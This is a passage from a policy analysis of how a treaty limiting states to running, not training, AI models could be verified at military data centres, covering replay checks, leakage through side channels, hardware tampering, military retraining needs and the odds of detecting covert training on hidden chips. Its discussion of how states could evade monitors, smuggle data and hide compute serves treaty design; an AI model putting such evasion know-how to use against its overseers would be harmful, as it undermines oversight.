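|---|---|
| Review training for new methods | It cannot cover training on hidden chips |
| Monitor the content of inference for prohibited research | Users can disguise their work, and the operator must prove that monitoring is complete |
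| Review training data for prohibited improvements | The methods need more research |
| Monitor chips for prohibited experiments | Most definitions of prohibited research don't match simple signs such as power use |
| Run only approved models | Nobody can reliably show that a model is incapable of the research |

Under a strict inference-only rule, reviews of training and its data would matter mainly if the parties also permitted some training under supervision. Inference-only verification already tries to do the last two. Monitoring the content of inference would add the most, because it could detect an approved model designing a new training algorithm. But a person or trusted software would have to examine what military staff asked the model and what it answered.

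The remaining 12 mechanisms concern declared organisations that could carry out prohibited research. Scher ranks automated reviews of their code first, followed by resident auditors and monitoring software on employees' devices. Others include registering research plans in advance and testing new models for unexplained improvements. Some of these have precedents. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full time at nuclear power plants since 1978.

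Scher had in mind declared organisations such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which he describes as generally law-abiding. A defence ministry's laboratory is a harder case because the state that signed the treaty may itself be directing the violation. Under one mechanism, several employees would sign statements that they knew of no prohibited research. Scher considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary, and officers would probably sign false statements if ordered to.

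### What the rule would do at a military site

If the checks worked, the example site could not use its 10,000 chips to train a large new model. It could still run an approved model for any military purpose the treaty did not forbid. The site could use the same weights to summarise intelligence or to propose targets, and in both cases replay would confirm that it had used an approved model. Officers could also connect the model to new sensors, add recent reports to its database, rewrite its instructions and give it better planning software.

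A stricter treaty could regulate these changes too. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives example rules that would require states to register scaffolds as well as models and would prohibit certain uses. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch would be covertly using an approved model for a prohibited purpose. Scher and Thiergart warn that confirming that all of a model's inference has a given property would probably require substantial access and tight security.

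An army that changed its tools every week would be reluctant to submit each version to a rival for approval. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on which weights a site may run and leave most of the surrounding software unrestricted. If they also wanted to keep AI from selecting targets, they would need a separate rule about how armed forces use it.

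## Can military data centres be checked without exposing secrets?

Inspectors can learn a lot about a military data centre without reading what its staff ask the models, but every method reveals some information. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which a state has to be open to show that it complies, but believes that openness makes it less secure. They regard this as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. How much the tradeoff matters depends on which secrets an armed force wants to protect, because a method that hides one may expose another.

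### What a check could reveal

| Secret | Methods that could expose it | What reduces the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Replay, and any review of content | Hashes instead of content, an isolated replay server, or replay hardware that the prover trusts |
| Model weights | Replay | The same measures, or zero-knowledge proofs |
| Algorithms | Replay and most zero-knowledge proofs | Replay hardware that the prover trusts, or interconnect limits |
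| Location and layout | Chip registers, visits and cameras | Approximate locations, a separate site, or covers over equipment* |
| Tempo of operations* | Power meters, traffic counters and the flow of hashes* | Delayed or aggregated reports, and dummy requests* |

Asterisks mark inferences from how the equipment works rather than findings by verification researchers.

Network taps send the verifier only hashes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya) requires that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The replay server is the weak point because analysts' reports enter it in readable form, and at least one of its clusters runs hardware that only the verifier trusts.

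The prover also has to keep the original data in case the verifier asks for it, which creates a new target for spies (another inference). A year of text from the example site would fit on about 270 drives, and anyone who copied them would have every question the analysts had asked. Cankaya favours keeping records for a long time so that the verifier can re-examine them with better software. An army would probably want to keep them only briefly. If the verifier had to choose its samples within a week and the prover then deleted the rest, the archive would shrink to about five drives.

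Checking rules about how a state uses its models would expose more than checking an inference-only rule. Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier that reads every prompt and answer but reports only "permitted" or "not permitted". People would still have to examine what it flagged, perhaps in an isolated multinational committee, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this may be difficult to do without leaks. Few commanders would let a rival's officials read even a few targeting requests. With an inference-only rule, a replay server can compare outputs without anyone judging what they mean.

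Replay requires the model's weights, not just their hash. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this, but Cankaya notes that standard systems make the model's architecture public, including its number of layers. That does no harm if the model is already public, but it could show a rival how a classified model works. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture of convolutional networks, an older design used mainly for images, but their method still reveals the model's approximate size.

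A register of chips shows where they are. Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips could instead prove their general location by how quickly they answer servers around the world, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors look for chips in rooms that supposedly contain none, search for secret rooms and monitor the exits while they do so. These visits would reveal much more than the chips' locations, because inspectors at a headquarters would learn the floor plan and could see who works there. The operator could cover sensitive equipment, as managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

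The pace of operations is harder to hide, because a rival can learn that a site is busy without reading any prompts or answers. Suppose the example site normally produces 200 million answers a day, but produces 300 million on each of the three days before an attack. A traffic counter would show the increase, a power meter might, and the tap would send more hashes unless it sent them at a constant rate. Knowing about the increase could be more useful to the rival than reading any single prompt.

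In a monthly total, those three days would appear as only a 5% increase. If the total also arrived 30 days late, it would be too old to give warning of an attack. That delay would be acceptable for a GPT-4-scale training run, which takes the site 61 days, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only three days and would finish long before the verifier saw the figures. The operator could instead hide the operational tempo by sending dummy requests at quiet times so that the site always looked busy. This would not delay the reports, but it would waste electricity.

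### How much could a replay server leak?

Suppose a replay server secretly leaks 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) a second to the verifier. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits, so leaking all of it would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per weight is feasible, which would shorten the theft to about 32 years. Other secrets are much smaller and would take much less time to leak.

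| What leaks | Size | Time at 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 8 trillion bits | About 250 years |
| The same model at one bit per weight | 1 trillion bits | 32 years |
| A small military model with a billion weights, at one byte each | 8 billion bits | 93 days |
| A page describing a new training method | 24,000 bits | 24 seconds |
| A targeting request of 200 characters | 1,600 bits | 1.6 seconds |

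A leak of 1 kilobit a second would amount to 10.8 MB a day. The verifier in the earlier example replayed 3,000 answers a day, which come to about 3 MB at 500 tokens each. The leak could therefore carry every answer that entered the server, along with prompts averaging up to 1,300 tokens. Although limiting leaks to this rate would protect a large model for centuries, it would not protect the analysts' work.

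Sampling gives some protection, because only about one answer in 67,000 would enter the replay server. But a verifier that chose the samples alone could ask for records from the night of a particular operation. The two sides should therefore generate the randomness for sampling together, as they do for the numbers the tap writes into packet headers.

Test results can also leak information, because the verifier's hardware could be rigged to report false mismatches. Cankaya counts each false mismatch as a leak of one bit and suggests that the parties agree on a maximum number. The leak could be larger if the verifier learns which of 3,000 checks failed, because the choice of check can convey between 11 and 12 bits. One false alarm every three or four days would then leak about 1,300 bits a year, or 160 characters of text. Reporting one combined result each day would reduce the leak to at most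 one bit a day, although investigators would still have to find the record that failed.

Cankaya writes that even a few leaked bits could matter in the replay room, whereas a data centre can tolerate thousands of bits a second leaking to its owner. But the room might hold only three racks, so an army could guard it far more heavily than a whole data centre.

### How good is the estimate of achievable isolation?

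In MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), Cankaya estimates, from three weeks of research, that guarded facilities could limit hidden communication to a few kilobits a second, using parts that cost less than 1% of the equipment they protect. The estimate is for a data centre's owner smuggling data past the verifier's taps, however, rather than a verifier stealing secrets. Cankaya assumes the owner will cheat only if detection is unlikely, so a single discovery defeats the smuggling scheme. This reasoning is less reassuring when the verifier is the thief, because stolen military secrets remain exposed even if the theft is detected.

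The estimate rests on a standard formula for the most data a channel can carry:

maximum bits a second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

Limiting a radio channel with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz to 1 kilobit a second requires the signal to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Ordinary walls are not enough to block hidden transmissions. In one experiment Cankaya cites, unmodified memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimetres of concrete. Some metal enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies, but enclosures for AI racks would do worse because they need openings for air, water and cables. Cankaya would therefore add jammers, along with sensors that can subtract the known jamming pattern to find a hidden signal.

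Power cables are the most difficult part. Filters block high frequencies but have to let low ones through. By Cankaya's figures, a filtered cable could still carry 10,000 to 67,000 bits a second. A group of eight racks has 64 cables, which together could carry up to 4.3 million. He expects jamming to reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable. At 50 bits each, the 64 cables would carry 3,200 bits a second, which is most of the allowance. So the estimate is plausible only if the jamming works about as well as he hopes, and he lists a hardware demonstration among the work still to do.

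The cost estimate holds only for parts, not for guards or inspections. Cankaya estimates that the parts for eight racks worth $32 million would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value. The example site would need about 27 modern racks, so its parts would cost at most $600,000. He also suggests taking apart a random sample of ten racks to look for hidden devices. At this site, that would destroy more than a third of the racks, worth $40 million. Inspectors at a site that small would have to dismantle selected components instead.

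This level of isolation is more than enough to protect a large model's weights, but it is inadequate for prompts and algorithms by Cankaya's own standard. To protect those, an army would need either far better shielding around the replay room or hardware that only the army trusts. The second option seems better suited to classified work. A protocol such as Reuter and colleagues' would base its proof on the structure of the computation, so the rival's equipment would never handle a readable prompt. But the protocol needs much more testing before a rival should rely on it.

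### Verification equipment as a tool for spying or sabotage

Even if the design is sound, the verifier might supply devices that do more than they should. Visual inspection can't rule this out for computer chips. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a flaw in a chip by changing how its silicon was treated. Because they added no parts, the flaw was nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

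His design therefore relies on joint inspection only for simple parts, such as the fibre splitters. Either side can examine these under a microscope, and engineers could make them easy to swap so that the prover can send one to a laboratory at short notice. The prover assumes that the verifier's chips are hostile and controls what leaves them. The prover's equipment converts the chips' light signals into electrical ones and back, at randomised times, which removes anything hidden in the light or its timing. A splitter returns a copy to the verifier, which can confirm that the prover hasn't changed the message.

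Dismantling a random sample of devices discourages widespread tampering. Suppose the verifier delivers 100 devices and the prover picks 20 at random to dismantle. If ten of the 100 contain a hidden transmitter, the prover has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 20%, and one device may be enough for a spy. The prover should therefore also decide at random where each remaining device goes, so that the verifier can't send a doctored one to the most sensitive room.

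A hostile state could also recruit the inspectors. Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Baker and colleagues list staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among their verification methods, and want whistleblowing to be private and narrow in scope. At classified sites, this would presumably mean a list of permitted questions that covered training but not current operations.

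Sabotage might worry a commander more than spying. A splitter only copies the traffic, but the traffic has to pass through a device that limits it or rewrites packet headers. If that device failed during a battle, analysts would lose access to their models. Lucid Computing suggests putting two limiters in series, one from each state, which would let either state cut the connection. An unexpected demand for a memory wipe could also take a rack out of service for 43 minutes.

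Baker and colleagues warn about verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would make a deliberate shutdown harder, but it wouldn't protect against a defect the manufacturer hid in the device. The army could have a sealed bypass switch for emergencies. Breaking the seal would immediately restore the connection and alert the verifier, and the parties would treat the chips' work as unverified until inspectors returned. An army might abuse the switch, but it could hardly use it often enough for a two-month training run without attracting attention.

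### Keeping AI data centres away from military bases

Scher and Thiergart recommend against placing AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because the greater risk of leaking sensitive information there could make it much harder to inspect the data centres or even track their chips. They rate this measure as highly feasible within one to two years. Harack and colleagues also list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, when possible, as a best practice.

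There is a strong case that putting the AI chips in a separate compound would make inspection easier. At the example site, inspectors could search every room housing the 10,000 chips without passing aircraft hangars or command posts. The verifier's radio sensors, which detect hidden transmissions from the racks, would be less likely to pick up the base's radar and communications. Scher and Thiergart also recommend separating AI chips from other computers, because other computing that uses a lot of power would interfere with checks on electricity use.

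Moving the chips wouldn't slow the models noticeably. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a data centre 500 kilometres away adds roughly five milliseconds to each exchange. The greater danger is that an enemy could cut the cables or strike the building, which would be outside the base's air defences and whose address the enemy would know from the treaty. The army could add air defences and troops, but the new site would then start to become another sensitive military facility.

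Separation is therefore a reasonable rule for large data centres that do intelligence analysis, logistics and planning in peacetime. It is much less reasonable for the computers that a force expects to need after its long-distance links fail. A compromise would be to put the chips in a separate building at the edge of a base, with its own entrance and power supply. Inspectors would see less of the base than if the chips were inside its headquarters, and the base's defences would still protect the chips.

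### Ships, aircraft and forward bases

Computers on ships, aircraft and forward bases can't move to a separate compound because they have to work where the force is. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort, which they attribute to technical limits and political sensitivities. Their rating concerns detailed rules about what such devices do, which are harder to verify than a ban on using them to train a large model.

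Most mobile military computers are too small to train a model like GPT-4. A ship with one server of eight H100s would need about 210 years at 40% utilisation to match that training. A hundred such ships could do it in about two years if they worked as efficiently as a single data centre, but they would have to exchange updates by radio, and a 1 TB update would take 22 hours over a satellite link of 100 megabits a second. A treaty could leave servers of this size uninspected and count them when the ships are in port.

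A forward base might have a shipping container with a full rack of 72 modern chips. Twenty-seven such racks would equal the example site, so a single rack could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 79 days, or 40 days with 8-bit numbers. If forward bases were exempt, an army could rebuild the site out of containers. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train across many locations with little loss of efficiency. In that case, the containers wouldn't have to be in the same place.

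A sealed tap could travel with each container and record the container's computing for inspectors to check on its return. But Cankaya doubts that seals alone will be reliable against a highly capable state in the near future. He assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment continuously, and no army would take a rival's guards to the front. A cap on the number of deployed racks would be easier to enforce, but it would have to be low. Two racks working together would need more than two years to match GPT-4's training, while ten would need about 24 weeks. Using 8-bit numbers would halve both times.

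## What would armed forces lose if they could not train models?

Armed forces mostly use large AI models that companies have already trained, so most of that use could continue under a rule that allowed running models but not training them. They could no longer adapt models to their own sensors, enemies and secret data. They would also stop receiving better models from companies, because companies could no longer train models either.

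### What armed forces run and what they train

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of these contracts, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for warfighting, decision-making, logistics and intelligence, and the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the department's classified networks.

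The underlying models are commercial. Anthropic's Claude reached the classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which ran the software platform, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the cloud service, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic later insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon began to replace it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) names OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among the firms that agreed to supply those networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September 2026, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

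For unclassified work, staff use a separate platform called GenAI.mil, which had more than 1.7 million users by August 2026, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). The department told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The department was describing its own product, but its account suggests how much a force can gain from existing models.

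In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was still discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes an accredited data centre that would hold a copy of the model and the classified data, which the Pentagon would continue to own. The Pentagon intended to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images. At the time, models could use classified reports to answer questions but were not trained on them. Earlier training contracts covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

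The evidence on China comes mainly from procurement documents, in which units of the People's Liberation Army invite bids. McFaul and Bresnick, with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have analysed thousands of these documents. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images, and another request was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in six months. Reuters, in a report in BusinessWorld, said it had found a dozen such tenders but could not verify all the ones Jamestown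 had seen.

These documents show what units asked for, which may differ from what they received. McFaul and Bresnick also acknowledge that the documents can't show how many American chips the PLA uses. The purpose of a request is sometimes unclear too. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two existing language models. The larger model has 70 billion weights and would fit on two or three of those chips, so the laboratory may have wanted the rest for training or for more inference. A cluster of sixteen is also the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.

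*Artificial Eyes*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work. A ban on all training would therefore interrupt adaptation that China has probably begun and the United States has planned.

### Why an army would retrain a model

A recognition model learns what a tank looks like from labelled pictures. If a new drone carries a thermal camera, the tank appears as a patch of heat, and a model trained on ordinary photographs may miss it. The Decoder reports that requests from PLA units cover ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space, so they would face this problem too.

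The enemy also adapts. Suppose a model finds 90% of an enemy's tanks in drone footage, but only 50% once the enemy fits them with metal cages. The enemy then changes the disguise every four weeks, and each change cuts the figure to 50% again. An army that needs one week to collect new pictures and retrain would find 50% of the tanks for one week and 90% for the other three, or 80% on average. If a treaty body took two more weeks to approve each update, the average would fall to 60%. With no retraining it would stay at 50%. These numbers are invented, but slow approval could remove most of the benefit of retraining.

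An enemy that captures a drone can test paint patterns and decoys against its model until one works reliably. If the army can't change the weights, the same trick will keep working on every drone that carries the model.

Armed forces would also lose the ability to train models on classified data. Commercial models have not been trained on most sonar recordings, radar signatures or intelligence reports, and they may not recognise a pattern that appears only across thousands of them. Armed forces may also want to change how a model behaves. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. Developers shape refusals largely through training, so a freeze would leave an army with whatever refusals its approved models already had.

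### How much computing these jobs need

Armed forces rarely publish the size of their training jobs, so the first four rows below are rough estimates. They use six operations per weight per token and 500 tokens a page. The estimate for the image detector is based on 100 billion operations to process a picture, three times as many to train on it, and 100 passes through the data. The last row uses the figure for DeepSeek-R1 from MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

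| Military need | Example | FLOP | Compared with training GPT-4 | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a new disguise | Retrain an image detector on 100,000 pictures | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 1 part in 7 million | No approval needed |
| Learn from a classified archive | Train Llama 3.1 405B further on 2 million pages | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1 part in 9,000 | No approval needed |
| Use a new kind of sensor | Train a new image model with 10 billion weights on a trillion small patches of images | 6 × 10²² | 1 part in 350 | Approval and monitoring |
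| Learn from a huge archive | Train Llama 3.1 405B further on 200 million pages | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1 part in 90 | Prohibited |
| Replace the general model | Train a model like DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1 part in 5 | Prohibited |

Retraining the detector is the most urgent battlefield job and by far the smallest. One server with eight H100s could do it in about 16 minutes at 40% utilisation, although collecting and labelling the pictures might take days. The estimates leave out failed attempts and reinforcement learning, and including them could multiply the larger figures.

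What armed forces would lose therefore depends on where negotiators set the limit. A literal inference-only rule would forbid all five jobs. MIRI's draft would forbid only the last two, and it explicitly exempts safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. A model that only recognises tanks is about as narrow, though other governments might not call it safe. The other absolute limits listed in *How to Catch a GPU* are high enough for an army to do everything in the table.

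### Ways to soften the loss

An exemption for small training runs would preserve most battlefield retraining. With a threshold of 10²² FLOP, an army could update its detectors every day and adapt a large language model to a moderately sized archive. But a state could also train a model with just under 10²² FLOP, start the next run from the result, and reach nearly 10²⁴ FLOP after a hundred runs. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count the total training compute across all versions of a model.

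Each new version of a model would need to be added to the list of approved models, or replay would flag it as unapproved. For the smallest jobs, the verifier could repeat the whole training run in the sealed replay room, starting from the approved weights and the army's pictures, and check that the new weights matched. This would take little computing for a 16-minute job if the army used software that gave identical results every time. Models that run only on drones might not need the check if the treaty left weapons uninspected.

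The exemption would also cover small experiments with new training methods. The regime in *The Closing Window* would restrict research that improves general-purpose AI, but an inspector might struggle to tell such an experiment from a failed attempt to improve a tank detector.

A less risky concession is to let armed forces update the documents a model uses. If an intelligence unit learns that the enemy has started moving fuel at night, it can add the report to a database, and search software will give the relevant pages to the model when an analyst asks about supply routes. The weights stay the same, so this creates almost no room for prohibited training. It suits planning, logistics and analysis of written reports. But even a prompt of a million tokens holds only about 2,000 pages, a thousandth of the smaller archive in the table, so the search has to find the right pages. Updating documents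 also does little for a small detector in a drone, which can't read a description of the new disguise.

Governments could instead approve larger updates jointly. For example, both sides might accept a new general model every two years, with the same training limit for each. This would keep models from becoming badly outdated. But every approved update would make the models more capable, and a state could hide a prohibited improvement in the new weights. Joint approval would also work poorly for weapons. China would be unlikely to approve an American update designed to find Chinese tanks, and in a crisis either side could delay the other's updates. Such disputes would be routine, so the treaty would need a procedure for settling them.

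A supervised training allowance (one of the four options described earlier) would avoid the veto. With a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP a year, an army could adapt a model to the smaller archive about 400 times or to the larger one four times. It could instead use the whole budget to train one general model with a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's training compute. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods, which would make it harder to test new algorithms under the pretext of adaptation. The army would have to reveal more about its training than under a small-run exemption, so the allowance is best kept for jobs that are too big for the exemption.

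### The case that a ban would be an unacceptable handicap

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two restrictions on use because it wanted software for "all lawful purposes". It would presumably object more strongly to a rival's restrictions on training. Michael has also called it a mistake to rely on one model, because the leading model changes every month and the chosen one might have fallen behind. According to CSET, China's armed forces are similarly impatient and favour prototypes and rapid acquisition. Soldiers could die if a treaty prevented an army from correcting a model that missed enemy vehicles.

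This is a strong argument against a ban on all training, but a much weaker one against a ban on large training runs. Most training jobs that an army can't postpone in a war are small, and Michael would have much less reason to worry about falling behind if nobody else could advance either. Armed forces could also still gain a lot without training, by making better use of the models they already run. For example, one American official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home takes four hours on government systems, where staff can't build agents or connect the model to their email.

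A war against a state outside the treaty is the harder case. MIRI's draft would deny such states large numbers of AI chips, which would keep them from training a frontier model. But an enemy with a single smuggled server could still retrain its detectors every day, while an army under a literal inference-only rule could not. This is a good reason to exempt at least small training runs.

### Would a mutual ban preserve the balance between rivals?

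If two rivals stop training on the same day, the one that is ahead keeps its lead for as long as the agreement lasts. In an open race, a side that is eight months behind usually reaches each new capability eight months later, but under a freeze it never does. A mutual ban would at least keep either side from pulling further ahead through training or surprising the other with a better model.

The size of that lead is uncertain. MIRI estimates that an American pause might give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up. According to DefenseScoop (2025), a Pentagon report to Congress found that Chinese progress in 2024 had narrowed the gap. The Chinese government would lose more from a freeze if it expected to keep gaining than if it expected to fall behind. Either the American or the Chinese government might rush to finish one last large model before the agreement took effect.

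American officials could see the same treaty as a loss. MIRI concedes that its agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead", presumably because American companies could no longer use their advantages to build better models. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing, while one that let China catch up would probably be unacceptable in Washington.

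Differences in chip stocks would matter more once models stopped improving. Suppose one side has a million H100-equivalents for military inference and the other has 250,000. If they run similar models, the first can analyse four times as much drone footage, or have its model attempt each planning problem four times as often and keep the best answer. A freeze on training doesn't reduce this advantage, which will grow if the first side keeps buying chips. Preserving the balance would therefore also require some limit on chips.

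A ban that covered small training runs would also favour hiding over searching, because camouflage nets, paint and decoys don't require training a model. An army that depends heavily on automatic recognition would lose more than one that relies on human observers or unguided artillery, even if both had identical models when they signed.

A freeze would probably leave other countries worse off than the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power (Bego 2026, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*). Many governments want their own AI because they fear depending on foreign suppliers. Under a freeze, those without a strong model would depend on weights from abroad, although they could run a model on their own chips once they had a copy. Bego also distinguishes the race to build the best models from the races to spread and apply them, where smaller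 countries are better placed. These last two races would continue under an inference-only rule, and an army with good software and well-trained staff could still overtake one with a slightly better model.

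## Does the rule encourage covert projects, and would they be found?

An inference-only rule gives a government that still wants new military models a reason to train them in secret. Whether it would do so depends on what it expects to gain, how likely other states are to catch it, and what it would lose if they did.

### When does cheating pay?

Let V be the gain from secret training over the best lawful alternative, L the loss if other states discover the project, and p the chance that they discover it in time to prevent the gain. The government gains V with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so the expected value of cheating is:

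(1 − p) × V − p × L

A state's expected gain from secret training is positive when p, the chance of discovery, is below V ÷ (V + L), where V is the value of the secret model and L is the loss if it is discovered. Suppose a state would gain 10 units from a secret model and would lose 40 if discovered. The threshold is 10 ÷ 50, so other states need a better than 20% chance of discovering the model to deter the state from training it. If a supervised training allowance let the armed forces do most of what they wanted openly, the extra gain from secret training might fall to 4, and a chance of discovery just above 9% would be enough.

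| Situation | V | L | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference only | 10 | 40 | Above 20% |
| Inference only plus a training allowance | 4 | 40 | Above 9% |
| Inference only with weak penalties | 10 | 10 | Above 50% |
| A secret model that could decide a war | 100 | 40 | Above 71% |

These values are invented, and no government could measure its own so precisely. But the formula shows that imperfect verification can deter cheating if the gain from cheating is modest and the penalty is substantial. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a similar argument using the cryptographic concept of a "covert adversary", an opponent that will cheat only if it can stay hidden. Verification deters such an opponent if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is large enough.

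A covert project is also more likely to be found the longer it runs. If other states have a 10% chance of finding it in any one year, they have about a 5% chance of finding it within six months and a 65% chance within ten years. A state that wants one small model quickly is therefore much harder to deter than one that needs a decade of secret research.

Discovery also has to lead to a penalty. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that this kind of deterrence works only if an alarm means that somebody cheated. If many alarms are false, governments will hesitate to act on the true ones. If they punished only half of the projects they discovered, the chance of discovery needed in the first row of the table would double to 40%.

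Deterrence depends on how likely a government thinks it is to be caught, which may differ from the real likelihood. A rival's secret ability to detect a bunker won't deter a general who thinks the bunker is undetectable. Verifiers therefore have some reason to publicize their methods, although this also helps cheaters evade them.

### Does an inference-only rule make cheating more tempting?

A treaty that forbids all military training clearly encourages covert projects in one respect, because the lawful alternative to a secret new model is an old one, which makes V as large as it can be. A literal rule would also make routine work a violation. Retraining a tank detector takes one server about 16 minutes, which nobody would notice, and an army at war would probably do it whatever the treaty said. Staff already concealing small jobs might then find it easier to conceal a large one.

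The gain from a covert project also grows over time. Under a freeze, a country that secretly trains a model keeps its lead until somebody finds out, whereas in an open race its rivals would train something similar within a few months. Training methods improve, so the same hidden chips can produce better models each year while the declared models stay the same. *Introducing Plan A* warns that if training a dangerous model ever takes only academic-grade hardware, anyone could hide enough computers to do it, and countries that distrust each other could no longer make a deal.

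The Plan A scenario limits the gain from a covert project by letting lawful AI improve. One of its authors explained in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, an AI Futures Project post, that new algorithms spread to covert projects but new chips don't. The scenario therefore lets declared computing grow quickly and restrains algorithmic progress, so that a hidden cluster falls further behind. A permanent inference-only rule would lose most of this benefit, because the additional chips could only run old models.

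The rule could also make cheating less tempting, because one reason to train in secret is the suspicion that a rival is doing the same. Suppose that 4 of the 10 units in the example come from what the model would do for the army, and the other 6 from fear that the rival already has one. Convincing evidence that the rival isn't training would remove most of the 6 and lower the threshold from 20% towards 9%, about as much as the training allowance did.

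An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy website, gives a reason to doubt that this reassurance would last. Each step to provide more assurance may expose valuable information, and efforts to limit the exposure leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more assurance. This cycle could be hard to stop at military sites, where both sides most want to limit exposure.

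A military exemption would almost eliminate the incentive to hide training, but only by letting the armed forces train any AI models they liked at their own sites.

Inspecting declared sites makes cheating more expensive, because a state that could otherwise train on the chips it already has must obtain separate ones and find a building, electricity and staff for them. If this costs C, cheating is worthwhile only when p is below (V − C) ÷ (V + L), so a cost of 4 units would lower the threshold in the first example from 20% to 12%. At the $4 million per rack that Cankaya assumes, the 27 racks needed to match the 10,000-chip site would cost about $108 million, or perhaps twice that on the black market. That price alone would not deter a large state, which would find it harder to conceal the racks than to buy them.

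Whether a strict rule encourages covert training probably depends on the state. A government that worries mainly about its rival's progress could feel safer under the rule and have little reason to break it. A government at war with a country outside the treaty would not get that reassurance and would miss lawful training the most. Exempting small training runs would reduce the second government's motive to cheat while only slightly weakening the first government's reassurance.

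### How many chips could a state hide?

Plan A offers the most specific estimates. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that investigators would trace 98.5% of existing chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. According to the supplement, a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips one year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That range is an 80% confidence interval. The 1.5% in Alexander's summary is close to its pessimistic end.

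Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the world stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents, the figure used here to convert these shares into chips. The training times below assume that all the hidden chips work together at 40% utilisation.

| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Time to match GPT-4's training | Time to match Grok-3's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of 20 million | 20,000 | 31 days | 1.8 years |
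| 1.4% of 20 million | 280,000 | 2.2 days | 48 days |
| 1.5% of 20 million | 300,000 | 2 days | 45 days |
| Plan A's median, at a later date | 1.5 million | 10 hours | 9 days |

The last row comes from the same comment, which gives the supplement's median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 7.5% of today's stock, far outside the range, and it fits only because Plan A's deal takes place later, when the world has many more chips. The world stock would have to exceed 107 million for 1.5 million to be at most 1.4% of it, and would be about 200 million at the middle of the range. If governments waited several years to sign, a small hidden share could be a very large number of chips.

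The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently and that China has only a year to prepare. A government that saw an agreement coming could start earlier. The estimate also leaves out any later discovery, a point one author emphasised in reply to a worried reader. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". The quoted range covers only a Chinese diversion. An American one might be easier to conceal, since American companies keep many of the sales records that investigators would need.

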